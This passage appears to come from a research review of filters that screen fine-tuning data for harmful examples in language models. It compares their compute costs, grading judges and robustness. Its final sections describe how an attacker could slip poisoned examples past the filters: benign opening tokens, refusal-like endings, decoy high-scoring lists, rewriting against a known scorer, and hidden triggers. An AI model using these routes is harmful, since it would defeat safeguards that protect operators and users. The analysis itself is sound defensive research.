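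It is unclear from the three tables of running times whether the times include the search for the best layer. This hardly matters for the compliance-shift filter, whose search takes one pass over 200 reference examples. LARF's search on Llama-3 generates 9,240 answers of up to 32 tokens each, or at most about 296,000 tokens. The responses in 10,000 Alpaca examples contain about 1.4 million tokens, but a model can process a whole response at once, while it has to generate answers one token at a time. The search could therefore add noticeably to LARF's ten minutes. It is needed only once per model, but the consensus-subspace filter needs it for three models.

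Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring a file takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning, which adds 25% to a four-pass job. This estimate leaves out the repeated training. With a contaminated file, GradShield detects a problem only after four passes of training. Scoring then takes the equivalent of one more pass, and retraining on the filtered data takes nearly four, so the total is about nine passes instead of four. A harmless file adds only the safety test to the original training.

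An activation filter with a fixed cutoff avoids repeated training only because nobody checks whether the cutoff was right. If the operator tests the fine-tuned model and retrains when it fails, training will probably take far more compute than reading the hidden states, so the filter's speed will matter less.

### Models, judges and data written to evade the filter

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The exceptions are LARF's medical experiment and a single test of the consensus-subspace filter on Llama-3-70B. Gains in these two experiments ranged from half a point to nearly 20 points, but the experiments used different data and training, and two are too few to show how removal works in larger models.

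The automated judges that graded the answers applied different standards. Wu and colleagues count an answer that GPT-4o grades 4 out of 5 as harmful, but LARF's removal test does not. GradShield's ASR relies on refusal phrases, so it would count a confused but harmless answer as a successful attack. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the answers for harm, and those grades mostly agree with their ASR.

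The activation filters may work less well in practice than in these tests because of how the reference examples were chosen. Li and colleagues chose theirs from 20 categories of harm and note that these roughly cover the categories in their three test sets. The filters might help less with kinds of harm outside those categories. Li and colleagues leave the choice of better references to future work. In one experiment, He and colleagues found that gradient matching became much weaker when they halved the number of harmful references.

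Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on data written to evade it. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could defeat gradient matching by keeping the first ten tokens of each response harmless. LARF uses only the end of the response, so an attacker might evade it by ending each harmful answer with a few sentences that resemble a refusal. Adding cautious text to a response could also lower the average that the compliance-shift filter uses. An attacker with an open model and known reference examples could score each draft and rewrite it until the score was low enough.

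Removing a fixed share of the data would make it easier for an attacker to get planted examples past the filter. If the filter always drops the 2,000 highest-scoring examples out of 10,000, an attacker could include 2,000 long, harmless lists that score even higher than the planted examples. The filter would then remove the lists and keep the planted examples.

Hu and colleagues ran one test of this general kind. GradShield's score favours answers that begin with "I", so they rewrote every harmful answer to begin "I can help with this". The attack success rate was 7% with the filter and 100% without it. The attack changed only the opening words and did not optimise the text against the score. Hu and colleagues exclude attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher or make the model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. A model trained on such data could pass the first safety test,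 and GradShield would then release it without scoring any examples.
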